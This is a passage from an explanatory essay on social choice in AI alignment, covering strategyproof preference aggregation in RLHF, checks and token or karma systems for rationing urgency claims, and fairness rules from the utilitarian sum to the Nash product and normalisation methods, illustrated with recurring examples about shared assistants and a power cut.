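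Kleine Buening and colleagues then get a better result by adding assumptions. They estimate how much weight each labeler gives each feature, allowing for uncertainty, and take the median for each feature. A labeler already above the median can't raise it by claiming a higher weight, though that would raise an average. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeler judges more comparisons, provided those comparisons cover the range of things the model might do. With enough labelers and comparisons, the model approaches the best average utility. The main added assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently, which fails if, for example, a shorter answer has to be less thorough. The median also gives a labeler with a sincere and unusually strong preference no more influence than one with a mild preference on the same side.

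*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features. This excludes many of the preferences that Hylland's theorem allows, so more rules are strategyproof. One family of these rules settles each question the model faces by a vote that records only which response each person prefers, so no one can exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

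In their model, standard RLHF can be strategyproof. The trained model has the same effect on everyone's expected utility as drawing a labeler at random for each question and copying that person's choice. In the usual statistical model of how people choose, a labeler who prefers a response by 1 unit of utility chooses it 73 percent of the time, and one who prefers it by 3 units chooses it 95 percent of the time. A labeler can therefore gain influence by answering more consistently than their real preferences warrant. If everyone already answers with perfect consistency, and the training questions match those the model will face in use, labelers gain nothing by lying. But then RLHF only counts votes, as the sum does when everyone reports the cap. The result about dishonest labelers is consistent with this because it concerns a method that chooses the policy with the best estimated score. Under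 that method, a small distortion can change the model's behaviour completely.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, which ignores intensity, can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite, as in the power cut. They found no such extreme pattern in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and driverless-car dilemmas, and the loss there was limited. Even so, random dictatorship, RLHF and the utilitarian sum each left some of the people who rated chatbot responses worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

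Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, settle for a weaker guarantee. They limit the probability that a group can win for its favourite response by lying, and the limit depends on the group's share of the population. At the strictest setting, a group of 10 percent can't raise its favourite's probability above 10 percent. Halfway between that setting and no limit, the maximum is 55 percent. Standard RLHF meets no version of this guarantee, because it can give a probability of 100 percent to the favourite of a group with barely more than half the population. Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, but a developer who has only pooled pairwise comparisons can't implement it, since populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons.

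### Checking what people claim

These theorems show what a self-interested party could gain by lying, not how often people lie. Evidence about chatbot users is thin. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite research finding that a substantial number of workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk falsely claimed experience, devices or personal characteristics to qualify for better-paid tasks. Someone asking a chatbot for help with an essay usually isn't competing with anyone, so this behaviour may not carry over to ordinary conversations. These studies also don't show whether current models give more to users who claim that more is at stake. A developer could test this by sending a model the same requests with different claims of urgency and comparing the responses.

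An AI system that can check claims doesn't have to rely on a rule that rewards honesty. Hao and Duan design such a system for phone users who report traffic conditions. Road sensors later show whether a route was congested, and the platform gives more weight to people whose reports were accurate. In their model, honest reporting is each person's best strategy, even if the sensor data are somewhat noisy. Taking the median report performs worse in this setting because it never gives full weight to the most accurate person.

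Sensors can detect whether a road was congested, but no comparable instrument measures how much Ben cares about a morning session. The system can still check facts that bear on his claim, such as whether he has a deadline at noon. This is another reason to use an objective standard of urgency like Scanlon's. A resident can show the building manager a breathing machine with no spare battery, but can't prove that losing it should count as 1,000.

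The number of checks needed depends on what an honest party would get. Suppose honesty gives Ben a probability h of receiving the session. A false claim gives it to him for certain unless a check exposes the lie, and then he gets nothing. If the assistant checks a fraction q of claims, lying gives him a probability of 1 − q, so honesty is at least as good only when

q ≥ 1 − h

If Ben would face a coin toss without exaggerating, checking half of all claims is enough to deter him. If he would otherwise get nothing, he has nothing to lose by exaggerating, so the assistant must check every claim. The assistant can save effort by checking only the claim that is about to win and moving on to the next if that one is false.

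Checks are also fallible. Suppose all 99 of the other residents invent urgent reasons to have the power cut tonight, and the check wrongly accepts 5 percent of false claims. About five would pass, enough to outweigh the one true claim if all claims count equally. A stricter check might reject the resident with the breathing machine, who may be unable to get a doctor's letter at short notice. Wrongly rejecting that resident could be fatal, while accepting a false claim to need a breathing machine would only postpone the power cut by a day. The system should therefore accept such a claim provisionally and check it afterwards. But a later check deters only people who expect to be penalized for a false claim.

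## Rationing claims of urgency across repeated decisions

A system that can't check claims of urgency can still limit how many each party makes. If Ada may mark five requests a month as urgent, marking a trivial one uses up a claim she may need later, so she has a reason to save them for what matters most to her. She compares her own requests with one another, and nobody has to judge whether she cares more than Ben. Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single decision.

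### One token for two days

Elokda and colleagues illustrate the idea with a highway whose priority lanes have room for half of the drivers each day. Over two days, each driver gets one token, which can be used for one trip in those lanes. Each day, a driver's urgency is high or low with equal chance. If too many drivers offer tokens, a lottery decides who gets in, and the losers keep their tokens. Priority is worth H to a driver on a high-urgency day and L on a low-urgency day.

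Nobody has a reason to save a token after the second day, so everyone who still has one offers it then. If q is the chance of getting in on the second day, a token kept until then is worth on average

q × (H + L) / 2

If nobody used a token on the first day, everyone competes on the second day, so q is ½. If the lanes were full on the first day, only half the drivers have tokens left, so q is 1.

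A driver with high urgency on the first day should offer the token, because H is more than (H + L)/2 and losing the lottery costs nothing. A driver with low urgency should wait if L is less than the token's value on the second day. The case for waiting is weakest when q is ½, and even then waiting is better if

L < (H + L) / 4, which means H > 3L

So if high urgency is worth more than three times low urgency, honest use on the first day is a driver's best strategy whatever the others do. If the ratio is smaller, honesty is still best when the others are honest, because q is then 1. Only the ratio between a driver's own two values matters, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change the driver's best strategy.

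If H is 5 and L is 1, honest drivers gain an average of 4 each over the two days, compared with 3 from a daily lottery. A controller who knew everyone's urgency could raise the average to 5 by admitting the high-urgency half each day. The token system falls short of this because a driver with two urgent days gets priority only once, while a driver with none uses the token on a day of low urgency.

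### Linking many decisions

This shortfall shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose Ada and Ben disagree about 100 questions, and each question is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to each of them. If a coin toss settles every question, each can expect a total of 75. Now suppose each must label exactly 50 questions important. If only one of them labels a question important, that person gets their way, and a coin toss settles the rest. With honest labels, each can expect about 87.5. Ada would like to label all 100, but under the quota, every false label on a minor question takes one away from a question she cares about more.

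Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general version. They start with any rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's. Each party reports its preferences on every decision, but a quota requires it to report each preference as often as that preference is expected to occur. The system then applies the rule as if the reports were true. It is an equilibrium for every party to be as honest as the quota allows. As the number of decisions grows, the results approach what the rule would achieve with full information, and a party that is this honest gets close to the expected utility the rule would give it, whatever the others do.

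Under the quota, a party can only rearrange its reports among the decisions. Rearranging them doesn't change the mix of reports that the others face, so on average it doesn't hurt them. If rearranging them helped the party, the original rule could have given that party more without hurting anyone else, so the rule wouldn't have been efficient. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later loosened a bound in the definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still holds.

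The designer has to know how often each party has each preference, and the preferences must be independent across decisions and parties. Even with the right quota, parties sometimes have to lie because their preferences happen not to match it exactly. If Ada must label 50 of 100 questions important and 56 matter to her, she has to label six of those unimportant. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the proportion of forced lies shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions.

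A wrong quota causes errors that don't average out. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, compare it to a grading curve in a class where most students deserve an A. A teacher who runs out of As has to give some of those students Bs, which may push students who deserved a B down to a C. They prove that if a doctor with 200 patients must prescribe three drugs according to a quota, at most 10 percent of patients can expect to get the wrong drug. If the quota understates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2 percent get the wrong one, even when the number of patients is large. But a designer guessing how often strangers have urgent requests could be wrong by far more than one point.

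### Bidding with karma

A karma economy doesn't require this knowledge. Each user holds tokens called karma, which they can't sell, and bids some of them whenever the resource becomes available. The highest bidders get the places, and each pays the lowest winning bid. The system then returns the payments to all users, in equal shares unless some users have greater rights of access. Here four users with 10 karma each bid for two places.

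| User | Bid | Gets a place | Pays | Receives back | Karma afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | Yes | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 5 | Yes | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Cleo | 2 | No | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Dev | 1 | No | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Cleo and Dev can now outbid the other two when their own urgency is high. The total karma stays the same, so the system can run indefinitely, and a user who overspends gradually recovers.

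Under certain conditions, the equilibrium of this economy maximises the Nash product of the users' long-run average gains. Elokda and colleagues assume that each user's urgency varies randomly with fixed probabilities, independently of other users and other days, and that there are too many users for any one to affect the price. Everyone receives the same amount of karma, so at a steady price everyone can buy the same number of places. Each user does best to use them on their most urgent days.

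To see why this maximises the product, suppose places are so scarce that nobody gets one except when their urgency is at its own maximum. If a place is then worth Hᵢ to user i, who gets one on a fraction aᵢ of all days, the user's average gain over having no access is Hᵢaᵢ. The Nash product is

H₁a₁ × … × Hₙaₙ = (H₁ × … × Hₙ) × (a₁ × … × aₙ)

Because the values of H are constants and the fractions must add up to the number of places per day, the product is highest when all the fractions are equal. Karma produces this division without anyone reporting H.

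Elokda and colleagues prove the result for several resources and unequal access rights, under a condition they call Nash balance. That condition doesn't always hold. Suppose there are places for half the users each day, and the users form two groups of equal size. The first group values a place at 2 every day, and the second values it at 9 on a quarter of days and at 1 on the rest. Karma gives everyone a place half the time, for average gains of 1 and 2.5. The product of long-run gains would be higher if the first group got places 75 percent of the time and the second only on its urgent days, for gains of 1.5 and 2.25. But then members of the second group could get more places by claiming to be urgent more often.

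Maximising the product separately for each day would mean ignoring urgency and holding a lottery. Maximising it over the long run takes urgency into account, because users can trade one day for another. The utilitarian sum also takes urgency into account, but in a simulation of 9,000 commuters by Elokda and colleagues, it never gave priority to people whose urgency was always 2, because enough others always had higher urgency. Under the long-run product, these commuters gave up some of the most popular departure times and got more of the others.

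People use karma less well than the theory predicts. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, ran an experiment with 400 online participants, who bid against each other in pairs for 50 rounds. Winning was worth 1 when urgency was low. In one version, urgency was high half the time, and winning was then worth 5. In another, it was high a quarter of the time, and winning was then worth 9. Always letting the more urgent person win would have raised scores over a coin toss by 33 percent in the first version and 50 percent in the second. The median group gained only 5 and 9 percent, mainly because people bid too much when their urgency was low.

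Still, when participants were ranked by how much they gained, all but the bottom tenth did better than people of the same rank would have done under random allocation, and the bottom tenth were mostly people who had stopped playing. The researchers also simulated a quota system that gave users about half or twice the right number of urgent claims. It captured about half the possible gain, more than the human bidders did with karma. The comparison somewhat favors the quota because the simulated users made no mistakes, but it suggests that a rough quota may be good enough where bidding would confuse people.

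Food banks in the United States have used a similar system for years. They bid "shares" for donated food, and each day the system redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks in proportion to the number of clients each serves. On a typical day, food banks spend only a small part of their shares and save the rest for when other donations are scarce.

### Paying with money or with votes

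Money can reveal intensity even in a single decision. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each party states what every outcome is worth to it in money. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each party for the loss its participation causes the others. If one session with an assistant is worth $30 to Ada and $20 to Ben, Ada gets it and pays $20, which is what Ben loses because of her. Ben could win by claiming $40, but he would then pay $30 for something worth $20 to him.

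This mechanism adds up what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose the resident with the breathing machine has only $50, and each of the 99 neighbours would pay $1 to have the power cut tonight. The power is then cut tonight, because $99 exceeds $50. Similar worries about fairness have limited road tolls. Critics nicknamed American toll lanes "Lexus lanes", and when New York introduced its congestion charge in January 2025, the peak price was $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed. Lalley and Weyl add in *Quadratic Voting* that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested that his exact scheme was usually impractical.

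Quadratic voting is a simpler alternative for yes-or-no decisions. A person can buy any number of votes, but v votes cost v², so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. Suppose the result is worth w to a voter and each extra vote has a probability p of changing it. Someone who already has v votes pays about 2v for a little more voting power, per vote, and gains pw. The voter therefore stops at

v = pw / 2

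If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to w, and the side with the higher total value wins. *Voting Squared* (2015) presents this as a solution to the problem of intense preferences in democratic politics. But if people pay for votes with money, w is again measured in money, and a rich voter can express a mild preference as strongly as a poor voter expresses a desperate one.

As Election Law Blog recounts, the scheme's advocates Eric Posner and Glen Weyl later replaced money with credits, which every voter receives in equal numbers. Suppose Ada has 100 credits for two ballots worth 3 and 4 to her, and an extra vote is equally likely to matter in either. She does best to cast 6 votes in the first and 8 in the second, which uses all her credits (6² + 8² = 100). If the ballots were worth 300 and 400 to her, she would cast the same votes. Credits remove the advantage of wealth,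 but they also remove all information about whether Ada cares more than Ben. The credits must also be impossible to sell. *Impartiality and Democracy* describes the objection that vote trading puts the poor at a further political disadvantage, and a market in credits would invite that objection again.

### Priority requests to a shared assistant

Suppose ten colleagues share an AI assistant that can do one job immediately each hour and leaves the others until the evening. If priority depends on tokens, the assistant doesn't have to interpret pleas, and users gain nothing by calling a routine job desperate.

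*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which users don't have to choose bids. Each hour, a user either asks for priority or doesn't, and the system picks at random among those who ask. The winner pays half the maximum price if nobody else asked, two thirds if one other person did, and more as more people ask. Over a long period, a user who asks only in the tenth of hours that matter most to them gets at least 62.5 percent of the benefit of having priority in all those hours. This holds even if the other nine users conspire against them, and the designer doesn't need to know how anyone's urgency varies.

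No system could guarantee much more, because people's urgent hours overlap. If each of the ten has urgent work in a random tenth of hours, nobody has any in about 35 percent of hours (0.9¹⁰), while several people have some in others. At most 65 percent of the urgent work can then get priority. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) proves that this limit applies even if everyone's urgency is known in advance.

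Some decisions affect all ten users, such as which shared database the assistant should update first. For shared goods, *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) shows how to convert a payment mechanism into a token system. The designer runs the mechanism in every round but charges each party in artificial currency from a fixed budget, and counts a party's reports as zero once its remaining budget might not cover the charge.

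The designer must also decide which requests draw on the same budget. In Elokda and colleagues' model, combining two karma economies leaves nobody worse off if the combined economy has an equilibrium, because everyone has enough karma for the access they had before. But they warn that if people could use the same karma for heating and for faster travel, some might accept cold homes and harm their health, which the model doesn't account for. An assistant with a single budget for formatting slides and answering medical questions would pose a similar risk.

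### Constant needs, emergencies and extra accounts

Suppose Ada is blind and relies on the assistant to read documents to her, so any delay stops her work. Ben finds every delay slightly annoying. On a common scale, priority is always worth 100 to Ada and 1 to Ben. Neither has less urgent hours to trade for more urgent ones, so a token system gives both the same amount of priority. Elokda and colleagues defend this by arguing that everyone would exaggerate if a larger scale earned more priority. That is a good reason not to rely on Ada's own numbers, but others can confirm that she is blind. The designer could give her twice Ben's access rights, so that she received twice as much of the returned karma. Choosing that weight requires an interpersonal comparison, and the bids provide no evidence for it.

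A single emergency can also exceed a user's budget. In the theoretical equilibrium for the karma experiment, less than 1 percent of the possible benefit is lost because urgent users have too little karma to outbid others. But high urgency there was worth at most nine times as much as low urgency. If the resident with the breathing machine spent most of her karma last week, a neighbour with a fuller account can outbid her tonight to watch a film. Even if both accounts are full, the neighbour can match her highest bid. Emergencies need a separate channel that requires no tokens and relies on checking the facts of each claim.

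Users can get more karma by opening extra accounts. If every account receives the same amount, one of the ten colleagues who opens nine extra accounts controls 10 of the 19 accounts and receives 53 percent of the karma. Starting new accounts at zero only delays this, because accounts that never bid still receive a share of everyone else's payments. In the experiment, the software entered bids of zero for people who had stopped playing, and their balances rose to the maximum. The researchers tried to keep out duplicates by admitting only one participant from each block of internet addresses. An employer can tie each account to a member of staff, but a public assistant with anonymous sign-up would have to verify its users' identities before it could ration their claims.

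## Rules between the sum and the product

Tokens give Ada, who is blind, no more priority than Ben, and they don't help with a decision that comes up only once. A designer who wants a greater need to influence a decision without determining it can look for a rule between the sum and the product.

Ada and Ben again divide 100 hours of an assistant's time. Ada still values x hours at √x, while Ben has a long, uniform task and values every hour equally. Suppose the designer has a common scale on which all 100 hours would be worth 10 to Ada and 30 to Ben. Maximising the sum gives Ben 97 hours, and maximising the product gives him 67.

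### A dial from the sum to the smallest gain

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe a family of rules called alpha fairness, which connects the sum and the product through one parameter, α. If gᵢ is party i's gain over the fallback, the rule picks the outcome with the highest value of

g₁^(1−α) / (1 − α) + … + gₙ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian sum. When α is 1, the sum of the logarithms of the gains replaces this formula, and the result is the Nash product. As α grows without limit, only the smallest gain matters. If Ben has gained four times as much as Ada, one more unit for her counts as much as 4^α more units for him. That is 2 units when α is ½, 4 when α is 1 and 16 when α is 2.

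This table shows Ben's hours under each rule, first on the designer's scale and then after his utilities triple. The last column applies the same rules to the power cut, where one resident has 1,000 at stake, the 99 others have 1 each, and each person's fallback is the option they like less.

| α | Ben's hours (100 hours worth 30 to him) | Ben's hours (100 hours worth 90 to him) | Chance that the power stays on tonight |
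|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 97 | 99.7 | 100% |
| ½ | 83 | 91 | 9% |
| 1 (product) | 67 | 67 | 1% |
| 2 | 49 | 34 | 0.3% |
| No limit (smallest gain) | 28 | 11 | 0.1% |

Tripling Ben's utilities gives him more hours when α is below 1 and fewer when α is above 1. If Ben is a utility monster whose utilities keep growing, his share approaches all of the hours for any α below 1, though more slowly when α is higher. When α is above 1, the rule favors whoever seems to gain least, like Garrabrant's Oscar the Grouch.

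A high α doesn't protect the resident with the breathing machine, because these rules compare gains, and a 0.1 percent chance of keeping the power on already gives her as large an expected gain as a nearly certain power cut gives each neighbour. If the designer instead compared how well off people would end up, a resident who couldn't breathe would be the worst off, and the power would stay on. Shilov and colleagues show that such a rule needs only judgements about who is worse off than whom, and no units.

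The effect of scaling up an agent's numbers also depends on whether they measure gains or costs. In *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026), two agents at first split one unit of charge evenly. Tripling the first agent's costs makes it look worse off, so the rule that favours the worst-off gives it more of the charge. Tripling Ben's gains had the opposite effect, making him look better off and reducing his share.

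Every value of α except 1 requires a common unit. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes a common unit and a fixed reference point for everyone's gains, and derives the whole family of rules. Tripling everyone's gains then changes no ranking, but tripling only Ben's can. Even the product rule can become sensitive to units if a program uses shortcuts to apply it. One version of the method in *FairFRESH* (2026), which recommends food to households, hands out items one at a time, and the units can then determine who picks first.

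According to *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024), a common criticism is that it is hard to tell in advance which α suits an application. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects that bargaining theories assume a fallback, which weakens them as arguments for fairness, including Nash's argument, which might otherwise seem to favour an α of 1. A designer could instead work out α by asking people how many units they would take from someone who has gained four times as much as Ada to give her one.

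### Giving every party the same range

A designer who has no common unit can create one by normalisation. Relative utilitarianism, for which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic argument in 1999, sets each party's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. It then adds the rescaled utilities:

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

This treats all 100 hours as equally valuable to both users, which gives Ben 75, as in the earlier comparison of scales.

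This rule's weakness is that an option nobody wants can change the decision. Suppose Ada values option x at 1 and y at 0, while Ben values them at 0 and 1, so the totals are equal. Then someone adds an option z, worth 0 to Ada and −9 to Ben.

| Option | Ada | Ben | Ada, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

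Ben's range has grown from 1 to 10, so the gap between x and y now counts for only 0.1 for him, and x wins. He could restore the tie by pretending not to mind z. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that a normalisation that respects unanimous preferences cannot rule out lying or the influence of irrelevant options unless it makes one party a dictator.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest the same remedy as for the fallback, which is to ignore any option that is worse than another for some party and better for none. This excludes z and restores the tie. But if z were worth 1.1 to Ada, it would stay in the calculation, and x would still win. Ada could therefore gain by proposing options that Ben dreads.

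With only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent has exactly 1 at stake, so the rule chooses the option more people prefer, as the capped sum did. The power cut therefore happens tonight, as the 99 neighbours want.

Peitler and Schlag discuss a remedy, which is to extend each person's scale to outcomes that are possible but not on offer. They use an example from David Pearce in which four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other, but a fifth child dies under the first. If the scale covers only these two options, the first wins by four votes to one. If it also covers other possible outcomes, including the death of each of the other children, the extra toy might be worth only a thousandth of a child's range. The four gains would then add up to 0.004, against almost 1 for the fifth child's life, so the second option would win.

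Dhillon and Mertens defended this version, which would also protect the resident if a more convenient evening were worth a thousandth of each neighbour's range. But it treats everyone's full range as equally important, and somebody has to decide which outcomes are possible. If the resident believed in hell, damnation would set the bottom of her scale, and even losing her machine might count for little.

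### Equal variance and equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalising the variance instead of the range. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they intend the argument to apply to people's preferences too. Their aim is equal say, meaning that theories the person finds equally credible should have equal influence. The rule picks the outcome with the highest value of

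u₁/σ₁ + u₂/σ₂ + … + uₙ/σₙ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of party i's utilities across the options, which is the square root of their variance.

In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if she were only 0.000001 percent confident in the second theory.

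The range doesn't depend on how a party's values are spread between the extremes. Suppose there are 100 options. One party rates half of them 0 and half 1, while another rates one at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. Their ranges are the same, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Equalising the variance therefore increases the weight of the second party's differences, relative to the first party's, about sevenfold.

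Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the 0-to-1 scale is arbitrary, because one could just as well give everyone the same distance between the worst option and the average. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Sen's alternative favours some parties over others with mirror-image preferences. If one party loves a single option out of ten, another hates a single option, and each is indifferent among the other nine, Sen's alternative makes the first party's preference count nine times as much. Equalising the variance gives both preferences equal weight. They also state the idea of equal say formally in two ways, and find that variance is the only measure that follows from reasonable assumptions in both.

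If the calculation weights every division of the 100 hours equally, equalising the variance gives Ben 62.5 hours. But if the designer considers only divisions that give each user between 40 and 60 hours, Ben gets about 50. The result depends on the set of options as much as it did for the range, and adding z still makes x win.

MacAskill and colleagues would therefore measure the variance across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each was before the person learned anything about the world. One reason they give is that setting the scale separately for each decision can lead to cycles. If three users rank three writing styles ABC, BCA and CAB, and each decision is between two styles, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. They concede that people often won't know where an option falls among all possible options, but they are proposing a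 standard of what is right and not a procedure for reaching decisions, which the designer of an AI also needs.

Equal say is also a questionable goal. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, which makes their principle easier to defend when the parties are people. They also suggest that fairness could justify reducing a utility monster's influence even if its preferences really are stronger. But the principle also reduces the influence of someone in greater need, and it would give a thermostat as much say as a person.

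### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. Let Gᵢ be the largest gain party i could have if the rule ignored everyone else's interests. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction β of that gain, and makes β as large as possible:

gᵢ = β × Gᵢ for every party i

Ben gets 62 hours, so each user gets 62 percent of the most they could have had. Changing anyone's units makes no difference. *Operational Research* (2023) describes this rule as a kind of normalised maximin that addresses a weakness of the Nash product, under which some people can lose when better options become available.

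For example, suppose three options give Ada and Ben gains of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Both rules choose the third. If a fourth option worth (1, 0.7) is added, maximising the product selects it, and Ben's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though the old compromise is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery with a 77 percent chance of the new option and a 23 percent chance of Ben's favourite, (0, 1), which gives each of them an expected gain of 0.77.

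Giving everyone the same fraction of their best outcome can be wasteful. Suppose two users want only the morning session and a third wants only the evening. The first two can each get at most half of the morning, so the third gets only half of the evening, and nobody uses the other half. A designer can fix this by helping the worst-off first, then the next worst-off, and so on.

The rule also doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. In the power cut, it gives both options a 50 percent chance, because that makes every resident's expected fraction equal. This is much better for the resident with the breathing machine than the 1 percent chance she gets under the product. But she would also get a 50 percent chance if the choice were only about the colour of the stairwell and the other 99 residents all disagreed with her.

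### Counting differences that people notice

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested a natural unit for comparing people's pleasures, the smallest difference a person can notice. Psychologists call this a just noticeable difference, and typically define it as the change that someone detects 75 percent of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop the idea. In their model, person i prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) is greater than a threshold δᵢ. Dividing each person's utilities by their threshold leads to the rule of maximising

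u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ

Argenziano and Gilboa's main assumption is that if only one person's situation changes, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, and be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. One noticeable step for Ada then matters as much to society as one for Ben. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that, for outcomes that differ by whole steps, society must add up the steps.

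The results often match common moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres from the car park when another driver may not, and a poor person notices a dollar that a rich person wouldn't miss. The ability to notice small differences is also harder to fake than a strong desire, because a blind test can show whether someone can tell two things apart, though people can still pretend that they can't.

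But the rule favours anyone who can distinguish finer differences. If Ada can distinguish 10 steps between no hours and 100, and Ben can distinguish 30, Ben gets 97 hours, as he did under the sum. If a mind that could distinguish 1,000 equal steps took Ben's place, Ada would get about nine seconds. The argument doesn't show that each of those steps matters as much to that mind as one of Ada's does to her. Someone who feels intensely but can distinguish only a few steps would get little.

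Argenziano and Gilboa recognise a version of this problem. Under their rule, the better of two bottles of wine goes to a connoisseur, whose tastes may be refined only because of past wealth. They reply that giving the novice good wine now could be worthwhile, since the novice would learn to appreciate it and society would later have two "jnd-producing engines". This argument doesn't apply to a novice who will never learn to appreciate good wine.

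The rule in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (Gerasimou, 2025) requires less information. Each party ranks the gaps between options from smallest to largest, and an option's score is the rank of the gap between it and that party's worst option. Suppose Ada ranks formal, neutral and casual in that order, and Ben ranks them in reverse. If neutral is a close second for both, each gives it 2 points and their favourite 3, so neutral wins by 4 to 3. If it is a distant second for both, each gives it only 1 point, and it loses by 3 to 2. Because no party can give an option more than 3 points here, the rule limits the influence of a utility monster, but also that of someone with a life-or-death preference.

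### Floors and thresholds

Another way to limit domination is to keep the sum but guarantee each party a minimum, mᵢ:

maximise u₁ + … + uₙ, subject to uᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every party i

If Ada is guaranteed 20 hours, Ben gets 80, however large his utility numbers are. Guaranteeing that nobody loses equipment they need to breathe resolves the power-cut case, and nobody has to estimate that breathing matters 1,000 times as much as a convenient evening. Moehler's rule also starts with a minimum, but then applies the Nash product.

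Above the minimum, maximizing the sum can still produce a one-sided split. With 1,000 hours to give, the assistant would still give Ada 20 and Ben 980. The designer must also decide what to do if there isn't enough to meet every guarantee, or if one party could reach the minimum only if everyone else lost a great deal.

Chen and Hooker describe a different hybrid, from J. N. Hooker and H. P. Williams, which gives priority to anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest. It maximises

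(n − 1)Δ + the sum over all parties of max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min)

where u_min is the lowest utility. This equals the utilitarian sum when Δ is 0, and favours the worst-off party alone when Δ is very large. Chen and Hooker think Δ may be easier to interpret than α. But it can produce sudden jumps. On the designer's original scale, Ben gets 97 hours when Δ is 13 and only 28 when it is 14. Chen and Hooker point out another flaw, which is that among parties within Δ of the lowest, only the worst-off party's actual utility affects the result. They address it by also considering the second worst-off, the third and so on.

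### Bargaining when stakes differ

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with a normalised sum. In one of their cases, a person is 60 percent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 percent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. The person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so refraining may well be right. If the fallback for each view is the option that is worse according to that view, maximising the product gives meat a 60 percent chance. A sum that normalises the range over these two options does no better, because it chooses meat outright. For the higher stakes to outweigh the higher confidence, the person needs a scale that covers other decisions too, or a direct comparison between the two views.

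But high stakes sometimes seem to count for too much. Suppose Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive. If she multiplies that number by the small probability that they can suffer, she may conclude that she should devote nearly all her time and money to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the Nash product somewhat more resistant to such conclusions than the sum, though not immune, and they leave open whether that is an advantage.

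Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think bargaining has the advantages that it needs no comparison between theories and that splitting one theory into two identical copies, each with half the confidence, doesn't change the result. Their 2019 draft still tentatively favoured a normalised sum, but the version published in 2024 leaves open which approach is better.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a different bargaining approach, which divides resources among theories in proportion to the person's confidence in each. They say philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars. Under such a rule, Heiyau would spend a tiny part of her budget on insects, however many there are. But proportional division gives no guidance when there is nothing to divide, as in the power cut.

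## Digital minds whose preferences are designed

The rules discussed so far take the parties and their preferences as given. But if an AI's preferences count, the company that builds it can influence the outcome by choosing what the AI wants, how quickly its returns diminish and how many copies of it exist. Strategyproof rules don't prevent this, because the AI can report its preferences honestly and still get what the company intended.

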